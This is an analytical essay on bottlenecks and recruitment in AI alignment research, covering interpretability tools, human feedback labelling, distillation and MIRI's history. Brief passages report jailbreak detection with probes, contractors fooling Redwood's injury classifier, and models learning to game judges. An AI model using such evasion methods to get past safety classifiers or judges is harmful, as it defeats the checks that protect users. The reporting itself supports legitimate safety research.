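Anthropic's account was also a job advertisement. The team had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers, so it had a reason to stress how much engineering mattered. But the account was detailed enough to make the claim believable. The team also wrote that it put little effort into infrastructure for an idea until there were signs that the idea worked, so the engineers became essential only after somebody had an idea worth scaling.

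### Who did what

The contribution statement in *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives a rough idea of how the work was divided. It lists 14 of the 26 authors under infrastructure, tools and core algorithms, and 21 under experiments and results, with ten in both. The remaining author, Shan Carter, managed the interpretability team and worked on the diagrams.

The overlap supports Anthropic's claim that its people switch between research and engineering, but it also makes the "engineers" among them hard to count. Jack Lindsey, for example, ran scaling experiments, built an interface for altering features, looked for safety-related features, and led the experiments that altered Claude's behaviour.

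Adly Templeton and Tom Conerly share first place in the author list, and most of their listed work is engineering or improving the training method. Templeton split the autoencoder across several processors, and both fixed bugs and enlarged the system for collecting data. Chris Olah, who led much of this line of research, appears near the end of the list, credited with "high-level research guidance" and with writing much of the introduction and discussion.

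These counts give the same weight to someone who helped with a code clean-up as to someone who built the main system, and they don't record hours or ability. They also leave out people at Anthropic whom the authors thank but don't list, such as the teams that trained Claude and maintained the computers. We can learn from a statement of this kind that the project needed a lot of engineering, but not whether a few very good engineers could have done all of it.

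### A simpler tool did better

More engineering could not solve the method's main problem, which is that nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with the results. Templeton and colleagues minimised a loss because they could measure it, but admitted it was only a stand-in for what they wanted. A different penalty they tried improved their measurements but made the features harder to interpret, and they did not know why. They thought they had probably missed most of Claude's features, and that finding all of them with existing methods would take more computing power than training Claude did.

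Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore looked for a practical test. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on how well sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals). They compared this approach with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds the results, and flags the request if the total is high enough. Training on labelled examples sets the weights. To check whether each method generalised, the team tested it on 3,850 examples that included jailbreaks absent from its training data.

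The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used a single feature from the autoencoder couldn't even fit the training examples. One that used about twenty features could, but it did clearly worse than the probes on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They no longer expected the method to be a "game-changer", and speculated that the field had put too much into it. One experiment alone would not have changed their decision, but other groups were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could do about as well on several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising.

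*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later addressed the missing list of true features by testing autoencoders on artificial data made from features the researchers had chosen. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder found only seven to nine per cent of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. This is worrying for the work on Claude, where one of the few available signs of success was that reconstructions accounted for 65 per cent of the variation. Artificial data may be unlike a language model's activity, but it lets researchers check the results against known features.

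This history gives some support to the charge that people choose such work because it is feasible, which John Wentworth calls streetlighting. Anyone with a few processors could train an autoencoder with a slightly lower error at the same sparsity and publish the result. Smith and colleagues wanted much less of this and more work on why the method falls short. They also gave a more respectable reason for the method's popularity. In 2023 it was reasonable to hope that sparse autoencoders would make every other task in interpretability easier, which would have justified the large investment.

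### What interpretability researchers reply

Templeton and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. A probe finds only what someone has thought to look for, whereas an autoencoder produces millions of features that no one chose beforehand. In one experiment, they asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude claimed it had, though a model of this type cannot do that. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When they strengthened it, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not forget things. They probably would not have thought to train a probe for dilemmas.

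They also tried steering Claude with directions calculated from only a few example sentences. This worked about as well as using features in two cases out of seven and failed in the other five. They conceded that simpler methods might catch up when more examples were available, and DeepMind's test had about 4,000 to train on.

Another reply is that DeepMind's test partly measured the wrong thing. One critic argued that it tested whether a detector generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if an autoencoder found exactly the right concepts. Smith and colleagues themselves thought that sparse autoencoders were still useful for investigating odd behaviour. They had used the features to discover that some of their harmless training examples differed from the harmful ones in formatting, such as ending in brackets, so a detector could have scored well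 without learning anything about harm. But they thought they could have found this without an autoencoder, given more time.

The argument over sparse autoencoders also gives some evidence about newcomers. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels did their study in a group that Neel Nanda, of DeepMind's team, mentored at MATS. In their summary, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe their results as having become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post. Smith and colleagues cited the study among their reasons for changing priorities. So two trainees helped change the direction of an established team, though they had experienced co-authors and a well-defined question. The following year, Kantamneni co-authored one of Anthropic's largest interpretability papers.

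Anthropic's advertisement suggests the same. The company asked for generalist engineers and said that the team's members had come from fields as different as neuroscience, physics and data visualisation. It did not say how long they had taken to become useful.

### A cheaper idea in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a long study built around a different tool. The team wanted to know which of a model's internal concepts it is ready to put into words. Their "Jacobian lens" measures how a tiny change in activity at one layer would change the activity at the final layer, where the model picks its next word. A single measurement depends too much on the particular text, so they averaged over a thousand prompts to get one table of numbers, J, for each layer.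 To read the activity h at that layer, they multiplied it by J and converted the result into scores for words, as the model does at the end.

The highest-scoring words often name a step in the model's reasoning. On a two-step question, the lens shows "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". When the researchers suppressed the part of the model's activity that the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complicated reasoning. They compare this part to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, which makes a small amount of information available to the whole brain.

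The lens needs much less infrastructure than an autoencoder. It requires a thousand prompts, while even the one-layer autoencoder study had 100 billion examples to shuffle, and reading it takes one multiplication per layer. But it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some readings make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring a model this way would catch every dangerous plan.

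The idea came partly from outside the field. Anthropic says in its *External commentary* on the paper that a model that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed with a colleague inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that the study was still changing while they discussed it with Jack Lindsey, partly because of their questions. The lens refines an older method, the logit lens, and an earlier study had already averaged similar measurements over several examples.

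Wes Gurnee and Lindsey conceived the method and connected it with theories of consciousness. Gurnee also wrote the first version of the software with Mateusz Piotrowski, led its development, and built the interactive displays with Adam Pearce. Piotrowski made the calculations efficient. Two others trained sparse autoencoders, which DeepMind had played down, and related tools for several of the experiments.

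| Work | What the researchers studied | Authors | Recorded division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Toy networks | 16 | At most six core contributors |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | A one-layer language model | 24 | Five core contributors |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 | 14 on infrastructure, tools and core algorithms |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 2026 | Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | Five on supporting infrastructure |

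The last two rows aren't quite comparable, because the 2024 category is broader and the later team could build on its predecessors' work. Still, a project of this size apparently no longer needed half its authors to work on infrastructure. Only four of the sixteen were also listed as authors on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, so most of the 2026 team had either joined since or been working on other things.

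### Ideas, engineering and good tests

Ideas and engineering both limited progress here, at different times. Dictionary learning had existed for decades, but interpretability researchers had little reason to use it until work on toy models led them to take superposition seriously. Between 2023 and 2024, the main constraint was engineering. Without it, the team would not have known whether its promising result on a one-layer model applied to models people use. After that, the field most needed good tests. Comparing an autoencoder with a linear probe didn't require exceptional talent and took much less engineering than scaling up had, and doing it thoroughly a year earlier would have saved the field some effort.

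Strong researchers could have done most of this work, as far as anyone can tell from the records. Someone in the first camp could answer that a few unusual people set the direction of the whole programme. Olah, Tom Henighan and Tristan Hume co-wrote all three Anthropic papers from 2022 to 2024, and contribution statements can't show what would have happened without them. Cunningham's group shows that others could find the method, but it too built on the toy models.

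The case is also a favourable one for the second camp. It is easy to find because it grew into a large programme, whereas most research ideas fail and never lead to a paper with 26 authors. Interpretability researchers can run an experiment and see the result within days or weeks if they have access to a model and enough processors. People who work on the theory of corrigibility have no test like DeepMind's, which compared a popular tool with a simple one on the same examples and produced a clear result.

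## Case reports: data labelling and distillation

The linear probes that outperformed sparse autoencoders needed labels showing which requests were harmful. Trevor Levin listed data labelling as useful work for strong people, and thought distillation might be another way for them to help. Labelling has usually taken less ability than his description implies, and good distillation seems to take more.

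### From comparisons to a score

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these preferences to train a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

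Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers to prompts. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the version trained to imitate the contractors' answers. Without this penalty, a model tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

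A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between two answers, and the reward model's scores should predict the result of each one. The usual formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, resembles the one behind chess ratings. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B has r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

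If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that a labeller will choose A with a probability of 73 per cent. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's choice, which is 0.31 if she chooses A and 1.31 if she chooses B. Training then adjusts the scores to make her choice more likely. The adjustment is about 2.7 times as strong if she chose B, because the model gave B a lower probability. With enough comparisons, the gap settles where the predictions match people's choices. If 90 per cent of people prefer A, that gap is about 2.2.

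The method still works when labellers are fairly careless. If those labellers choose at random a fifth of the time, A will win 82 comparisons in a hundred instead of 90. The gap in scores shrinks to about 1.5, but A's is still higher. A mistake that most labellers share does more damage. If most of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will learn to score the wrong answer higher, and collecting more labels won't help.

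### How skilled the labellers were

OpenAI hired about forty contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, using a test that selected for care and tact more than for technical ability. Candidates flagged violent, politically charged or otherwise sensitive text, ranked some answers, and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of six out of seven for the written replies. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

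The labellers who passed agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, so the screening didn't visibly make people more consistent (though people can agree and still be wrong). Both groups greatly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. Labellers even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so by this measure, training on a few dozen people's judgements improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

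However, the researchers, not the labellers, decided what counted as good. They told the labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Better labellers could not have settled which of these should come first.

An earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), found that labellers agreed with its researchers about 73 per cent of the time. Researchers agreed with each other about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent on the easiest, but about 95 per cent when they had discussed the comparisons. Leaving out the less reliable labellers did not help. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. It would have reached 81 per cent if the labellers' errors had been independent and the researchers always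 right, so either the labellers shared some errors or the researchers made some too.

Labelling mathematics is more demanding. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had contractors mark each step of solutions to competition-style problems as positive, negative or neutral. In most of the work, contractors stopped at the first mistake. The researchers wanted labels for each step because a reward model trained only on final answers will also reward solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The cleaned-up dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

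To take part in the main phase, a contractor had to agree with the researchers at least 75 per cent of the time on thirty test questions. The researchers kept mixing test questions into the work, removed people whose quality fell too far, and taught the others about common mistakes. Contractors could also see the correct final answer, though not a worked solution. This screening was harder to pass than the InstructGPT test, but plenty of people with a good school education in mathematics could probably pass it.

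The researchers then used the reward model to choose the best of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and it chose a correct one for 78 per cent of them. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 per cent, while a reward model trained on final answers alone scored 63.8.

Labellers had spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions in an early phase, so Lightman and colleagues began showing them mainly wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. They later tested this kind of selection with a large model standing in for the labellers, and estimated that each label taught a reward model about as much as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. By that estimate, 100 labellers working this way would do as much as about 260 labelling random solutions. Someone had to think of this method, but it doesn't look like an idea that only an exceptional researcher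 could have had.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Levin placed the second camp at Redwood Research, so one of Redwood's labelling projects is a good test of that camp's view. Redwood wanted a system that would continue a story without having any character injured. The injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a powerful AI system must never cause. One model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier blocked it if the risk of an injury was too high.

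In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe how contractors from Upwork and the data company Surge labelled 166,210 excerpts for the first classifier. The contractors then attacked it by writing descriptions of injuries that it failed to detect, and the researchers trained new versions on these. Redwood also built a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the first classifier with the tool, compared with 20 minutes without it. For the last classifier, the averages were 26 and 44 minutes.

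On randomly sampled text, the last classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries, the same number as the first. The team later wrote that the project had produced much less progress on alignment than it had hoped, and that its first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes constructing a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.1 per cent chance of containing an injury.

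The team blamed its own choices more than the contractors. It had told the contractors to get the lowest score they could while still describing an injury, so they wrote borderline cases, such as an indirect reference to a slit throat. It had updated the classifier only once during the final round of attacks, so they could keep using the same tricks. It had used models too small to learn much from the examples. The fact that some of these mistakes look obvious in hindsight is not evidence that a more gifted team would have avoided them.

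Redwood then moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check, because waiting for human contractors slowed the experiments. The labels had been good enough to show the method wasn't working, and the project needed better experimental design more than better labellers.

### When the model knows more than the labeller

Redwood had chosen injuries partly because non-experts can recognise them. Subtle flaws in proofs or software are harder to recognise, and a model that knows more than its labellers could learn to produce work that only looks right to them.

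In a method called sandwiching, researchers choose questions on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. They ask the non-experts to get good answers out of the model, then compare those answers with the experts'. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a version of this in 2022 with hard multiple-choice questions. People who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model or people working alone.

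AI systems that disagree can also help people reach correct answers. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they had not read. They answered correctly 60 per cent of the time unaided, and 88 per cent after two AI systems that had read the story argued for different answers. The benefit depends on the form of the debate, since Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a single written argument for each answer did not help readers. The researchers in all these studies knew the right answers, and none of the models was trying to hide a plan of its own, so the results are only mildly reassuring about more dangerous systems.

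Trials with people are slow and expensive. In *Automated sandwiching and quantifying human LLM cooperation*, Pung and Mukobi replaced the human non-expert with another language model and tested two methods of supervision on 163 questions. This makes the experiment cheap, but we can't learn much from it about the mistakes that people make.

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wrote about those mistakes in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that any method of training AI on human judgements depends on how people reason and when their biases mislead them, and that only experiments on people can show this. Many of the experiments don't need an AI system. Two people can play the debating machines while a third judges who is right. If they are right, the field needs people who are good at designing studies of human judgement, a skill that an Olympiad score doesn't measure and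 that few machine learning engineers have.

### From labelling to auditing

People now supply a smaller share of the labels. In 2022 Anthropic began using a model to judge, by a list of written principles, which of two answers was less harmful. The remaining human work became more specialised, and by 2025 companies such as Mercor were recruiting doctors, lawyers and scientists to write and grade material for AI developers.

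The change is easiest to follow in step-by-step labels like those Lightman and colleagues collected, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) traces it briefly. One automatic labelling method has a model finish a solution many times from a given step. If enough of the attempts succeed, the step was probably sound. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applied this method to reasoning about software tests. The researchers checked 450 of the labels by hand and corrected 46, about ten per cent.

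Another method is to ask a model to label the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) did this for a system that searches for information before answering, and the research team agreed with 84 per cent of the model's step labels in a sample of fifty attempts. The team also compared the labels with those of a more advanced AI model. The two models agreed well about final answers, with a kappa of 0.82 (one means perfect agreement and zero means no better than chance), but kappa was only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The team put the low agreement down to how subjective it is to judge whether a thought adds anything useful.

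In mathematics and logic, a program can sometimes check whether a reasoning step is correct. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) used the logic checker Z3 to find faulty steps, and *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. *LeanPRM* then trained a model on the resulting labels to judge proofs in ordinary language. It presents this approach as easier to scale than hiring experts and better grounded than relying on a model's judgment.

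Lean can't check whether a chatbot's medical advice is kind, or whether a safety argument is misleading. When no program can check an answer, developers have to rely on people or on models that learned from people, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* warns that models can learn to game judges of this kind. People still have to write the principles, settle hard cases and check samples of the automatic labels. Auditing fifty attempts is much less work than writing 800,000 labels, but auditors need to understand what the labels are for, so auditing suits strong researchers better than the original labelling did.

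### Research debt

In *Research Debt* (2017), Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who later worked together on interpretability at Anthropic, compared learning a field to climbing a mountain. Each generation of researchers adds stones to the top, so the next has further to climb. Outstanding tutorials and reviews could make the climb much easier, but most researchers treat poor explanations as normal. Olah and Carter called this missing work research debt.

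Their argument is partly arithmetic. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to understand it. Suppose a hundred researchers each write one paper a year and read everyone else's, at ten hours a paper. Each spends 990 hours a year reading. If every author spent another fifty hours making their paper clear enough to read in five hours, each researcher would save 495 hours of reading. Clearer papers would also raise the limit in the model above, where a field could follow up only fifty apparent advances.

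So it seems odd that so few people distil research. Olah and Carter say many would like to but have no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models, because other researchers don't count distillation as a real contribution. They don't think researchers want to look clever or dislike explaining.

John Wentworth gave a more practical reason in *Call For Distillers* (2022), the post that Levin relied on. Writing a good intuitive explanation takes so much work that it delays the next result. He once took about two months to write up mathematics he had already roughly worked out, and still didn't think the explanation was very good.

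He described two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller explains published work, as Rob Miles does in his videos about AI safety. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and writes up their ideas as they develop, as Mark Xu did with Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. An adjunct also speeds up the research by supplying examples. In William Shockley's account of research output, this sort of colleague could make up for an ability that a researcher lacks.

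### What a good explanation takes

Levin hoped that people who were technically fluent but not exceptional could do distillation. Olah and Carter are less encouraging, saying that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, and that the field can't hand the job to "less skilled non-experts". This rules out people who can't follow the research, but it doesn't contradict Levin outright, because strong researchers are experts even if they aren't exceptional.

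The skills Wentworth thought scarcest are also close to research skills. A distiller has to invent examples while reading a mathematical argument and find the simple idea behind it. People who do this carefully sometimes discover that the original argument is wrong, which is a research result. Some alignment researchers therefore doubt that distillation is separate from research.

A critic argued in *How to get people to produce more great exposition* that almost nobody knows how to write good explanations reliably, so encouragement and money would mostly produce mediocre ones. The critic wanted people to study what makes an explanation work and develop teachable techniques. Wentworth broadly agreed, and admitted that his call had not addressed the main bottleneck. But he expected great explainers to be unusually easy to identify, because even readers with less expertise can tell whether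 a piece helps them. Since readers may think they have understood something when they haven't, he suggested having them use what they learned. If he is right, Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that funders can't tell good work from bad largely doesn't apply to distillation.

Several people acted on Wentworth's call. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* offered a six-week course in groups of three or four, each with a facilitator. *Calling for Student Submissions* launched a contest meant to recruit computer science students, let them test their fit, and improve communication in the field. Adam Khoja, a student at Berkeley, won it by explaining Wentworth's research on selection theorems. The prize shows that the judges liked his piece, but not how much time it saved readers.

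Someone who later looked back on Wentworth's post thought some of the resulting pieces were great but many were mediocre, and had come to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. Most of the writers were still learning, so good explanations became harder to find among the mediocre ones. Another alignment researcher said most distillations he had seen, including many of his own, had taught their writers something but were useless to most other people.

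In a comment on *Another call for EA distillers*, a user called grant argued that good distillers need much the same skills as good researchers, and that most people with those skills choose research because it brings more status. The user added that newcomers can still write good but not great pieces if a senior researcher checks them for errors, which takes much less time than writing them. This is a smaller role than Levin seems to have had in mind.

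Distillation appears to need a strong researcher who also has an uncommon talent for explaining, though nobody has shown that it needs exceptional ability. A brilliant theorist may lack the talent for explaining. Better pay and status might attract more people who have it.

### The journal that tried

Olah and Carter published their essay in Distill, an online journal that Olah helped found and that tried to give people who distil research a career. It published interactive articles about machine learning, treated a clear explanation as a scientific contribution, and offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding explanations. In 2018 the editors said they were happy for Distill to remain a small "bespoke" journal, because its purpose was to show what was possible.

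*Distill*'s standards were demanding. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020), Sam Greydanus recalled rereading a textbook, watching lectures and working at a whiteboard to prepare one article, then deleting everything and starting again a couple of times. Olah and the other editors helped him. He found the process frustrating at times but believed it had made him a better researcher.

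Distill (2021) announced a one-year break in July, which became indefinite. Running a journal had created a lot of friction, and the volunteer editors were burning out. They were also no longer sure that a journal was better than having authors publish their own work. Anthropic's interpretability team now publishes long, illustrated web articles in a similar style, but those explain the team's own results. Distill's closure is evidence that this work is hard to sustain without paid staff, however talented the people doing it are.

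### Whether language models can do it

When *Call For Distillers* appeared, one reader asked when large language models could start doing distillation. Another thought that trying it with GPT-3 would be "mostly entertaining". Today's models can summarise a technical paper in seconds, so a newcomer who wants a passable introduction to an alignment paper no longer needs another newcomer to write one.

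Chatbots can also answer questions. The critic who wanted to study exposition pointed out that a teacher, unlike a written explanation, can respond when a student is confused. That makes teaching easier than writing, but teaching normally needs a knowledgeable person for every few students. A chatbot removes this limit if its answers are accurate. A beginner may not notice when they are wrong, so somebody who knows the subject still has to check them.

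Researchers could use Wentworth's test to find out how good these explanations are. They could give some newcomers a person's explanation and others a model's, then ask both groups to use the idea on a new problem. Newcomers might enjoy a fluent summary and still do badly on the problem.

Models are probably least helpful with ideas that researchers haven't written down. Olah and Carter observed that people often have a much better version of an idea in their heads than the one they publish, sometimes because journals wouldn't accept the extra material. An adjunct distiller can draw out the better version through months of conversation, but a model given only the paper has to guess at it.

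## What recruitment efforts of each kind produced

The distillation contest was a small attempt to bring new people into alignment research. Larger attempts go back more than twenty years. Some organisers looked for a few people of extraordinary mathematical ability, and others let almost anyone apply and selected the most promising. Nobody designed these efforts as experiments, so the evidence consists of plans, budgets, results and many complaints.

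### A bar that put people off

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). Around 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a recruitment page for it called *So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer*. A seed AI is a system that can improve its own program, and the institute hoped to assemble a small team to build a "Friendly" one, with goals that would be good for people. Years later, readers recalled the page in the comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. They remembered Yudkowsky explaining at length that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, and that people who weren't geniuses could donate or try for one of a few lesser programming jobs. They also remembered him saying that the team would probably work in Java, an ordinary commercial programming language. One reader thought such an ordinary tool didn't fit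 so ambitious a project.

Yudkowsky applied the same standard in person. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he recalled an eager volunteer who "didn't have a hope" of doing Friendly AI work. The man replied that if someone with a master's in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have trouble finding anybody. Yudkowsky commented that people can hardly distinguish levels of ability above their own. If so, recruiters have the same trouble judging candidates more able than themselves.

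By late 2009 the institute was trying to undo the impression this had made. Anna Salamon, who wrote the call for visiting fellows, said that more than one brilliant and capable person had not got in touch because they doubted they were good enough. She asked such people to apply anyway and let the institute turn them down, since the time spent reading an extra application was small compared with the loss of a good applicant. Several commenters confirmed that Yudkowsky's page had made them think they couldn't help. Yudkowsky replied that the page described only the programmers on the final team, not everyone the institute might employ, though he added that mentioning the Mathematical Olympiad would help to get his attention.

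An intimidating advertisement can raise the average quality of applicants and still be a mistake. Suppose ten readers in a hundred are good enough, and the advertisement scares off five of them along with eighty of the other ninety. A third of the fifteen applicants are then good enough, up from a tenth, and the recruiter has 85 fewer applications to read. But half of the good candidates are gone, and those who remain are the more confident ones, not necessarily the more able. An organisation that believes the future may depend on one or two people should not accept that loss to get a better average.

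### The visiting fellows

Earlier in 2009 the institute had published *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, mainly to find out who was interested. That summer fifteen people moved into a big house in Santa Clara, California, to work on its projects. The later call asked for people who got things done, tried to think rationally and cared about existential risk. "Dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" was on a long list of optional extras, along with web design and a legal background. Applicants began with an informal email, and the institute paid for room, board and, if needed, airfare. Nineteen people had written soon after the call appeared. One who wrote in January complained that he was still waiting for a reply, which suggests that reading applications took somewhat more effort than Salamon thought.

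The most famous early recruitment effort by the organisation with the highest bar was fairly open in practice. The selection criteria became a little more mathematical the next year, when *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) listed winning maths competitions among the desired traits and offered stays of one week to three months.

A Swedish software developer who spent five weeks there in 2009 had worried that he wasn't talented enough. He worked on a conference website and a forecasting tool, helped with papers, and read a lot. He later went back, looked for a programming job nearby, and planned to donate some of his salary. He mainly regretted waiting so long to make contact.

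The institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the programme cost about $15,000 a month. That would be $180,000 over a full year, more than a third of the institute's total spending of about $500,000. (The notes are inconsistent about whether every fellow received the stipend of $1,500 a month or only three people did.) The staff said the programme had almost paid for itself in donations. That winter's fellows were working on decision theory, formal models of friendliness, and why we see no sign of alien civilisations. The programme was due to end a month later and be replaced by a "Rationality Bootcamp".

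Donations are a poor measure of research, and Karnofsky wanted a better one. He argued that people with rare insight should be able to achieve something that many have tried and few have managed, such as a patent, a publication or a commercial product, even if the institute's mission didn't require it. He saw few such achievements. The staff replied that they had often changed direction (Yudkowsky had started a programming language called Flare and given it up), and that publishing advances in AI could be dangerous. These are fair explanations, but an outsider who accepts them can't tell an exceptional team from one that only thinks it is exceptional.

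*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) set out Karnofsky's objections to the institute in full. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed with the objections about its past competence as an organisation.

### Superhero mathematicians

Muehlhauser set out a new recruitment plan in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* in June 2012. Team members would need to be about as good at mathematics as an Olympiad medallist, because they would have to invent a lot of new mathematics. They would also have to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational, and so committed to reducing AI risk that a hedge fund couldn't tempt them away. He called such people "superhero mathematicians" and admitted that the number on Earth "may be very close to 0".

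Suppose one in five gifted mathematicians meets each of the five conditions other than ability, and that the conditions are independent. Only about one in three thousand would then meet all five. The Olympiad awards roughly three hundred medals a year, so it would supply about one suitable person a decade.

Muehlhauser proposed training the people he couldn't find. He thought mathematical ability was the hardest of these qualities to change, so the institute would look for that first, then teach AI risk and rationality, and give the few who became committed a three-month trial. He wanted young recruits, arguing in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* that they are more open to radical ideas, less tied to a career and better at inventing mathematics. The institute would spend about $30,000 helping to run SPARC, a free summer camp on rationality for mathematically gifted school pupils. It would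 also send students a book on global catastrophes and the opening chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan novel about scientific thinking. With more money, it would have people at the Olympiad too.

Commenters objected that recruits taken straight from school would need another five to ten years before they could do basic research. One commenter quoted a review of the evidence in which mathematicians' output peaks around thirty and later falls to less than a quarter of its maximum, while the average quality of their contributions hardly changes. He then remembered that he had once posted studies in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive. Another asked whether the institute would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, who was sixty, and Muehlhauser said that of course it would not.

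The medal drew the most criticism. One former medallist in a science olympiad recalled the questions as rather easy and said that two of his teammates had gone into medicine for the money. Muehlhauser replied that he meant a level of ability, not the medal, and asked for better predictors. Someone suggested original research, but research by students that young often depends on how well an adviser has chosen the problem. The Olympiad study described above, which came out years after this exchange, partly supports Muehlhauser. Scores predict output, but not strongly enough to find one person in three thousand.

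Paul Christiano, an Olympiad silver medalist, was already associated with the institute. A commenter who was evidently Christiano called himself "a very marginal IMO medalist" and said that people much like him would usually have missed out. Another reader suspected that many people who score highly in such contests attribute their scores to luck, and suggested that the institute collect details from everyone interested and judge for itself. Salamon had made nearly the same argument in 2009.

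The idea of giving books to prizewinners was still alive in 2019, when the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, gave Mikhail Yagudin $28,000 to hand out copies of the Harry Potter novel to winners of the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the books brought in one good researcher, the grant was cheap. But the novel is free online, and by Muehlhauser's account a surprising number of people in mathematics departments had read it by 2012, so a medallist who received a copy and later joined the field might well have come across it anyway.

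### MIRI's results and its own verdict

The institute, which became MIRI in 2013, had more success with workshops for people who could already do research. In notes that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that Christiano was developing a result from a workshop held the previous November. The result concerned Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define its own truth, because it could then express a sentence like "this sentence is false". Christiano and three others, including Yudkowsky, showed that a system can come very close to defining its own truth if it assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, and remains very slightly uncertain about what those probabilities are.

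In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician from UCLA, and four colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, which describes an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm treats probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader using a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Even people who doubt that agent foundations will help with alignment tend to regard the paper as good mathematics.

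Karnofsky had asked whether such work was likely to affect how AI turns out, and whether MIRI was recruiting the right people for that. MIRI's later statements aren't encouraging on the first question. In 2017 it began new, mostly private research and hired engineers as well as mathematicians to do it. In December 2020 it reported limited progress on the work its leaders had been most excited about. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought the whole alignment field was very unlikely to move fast enough.

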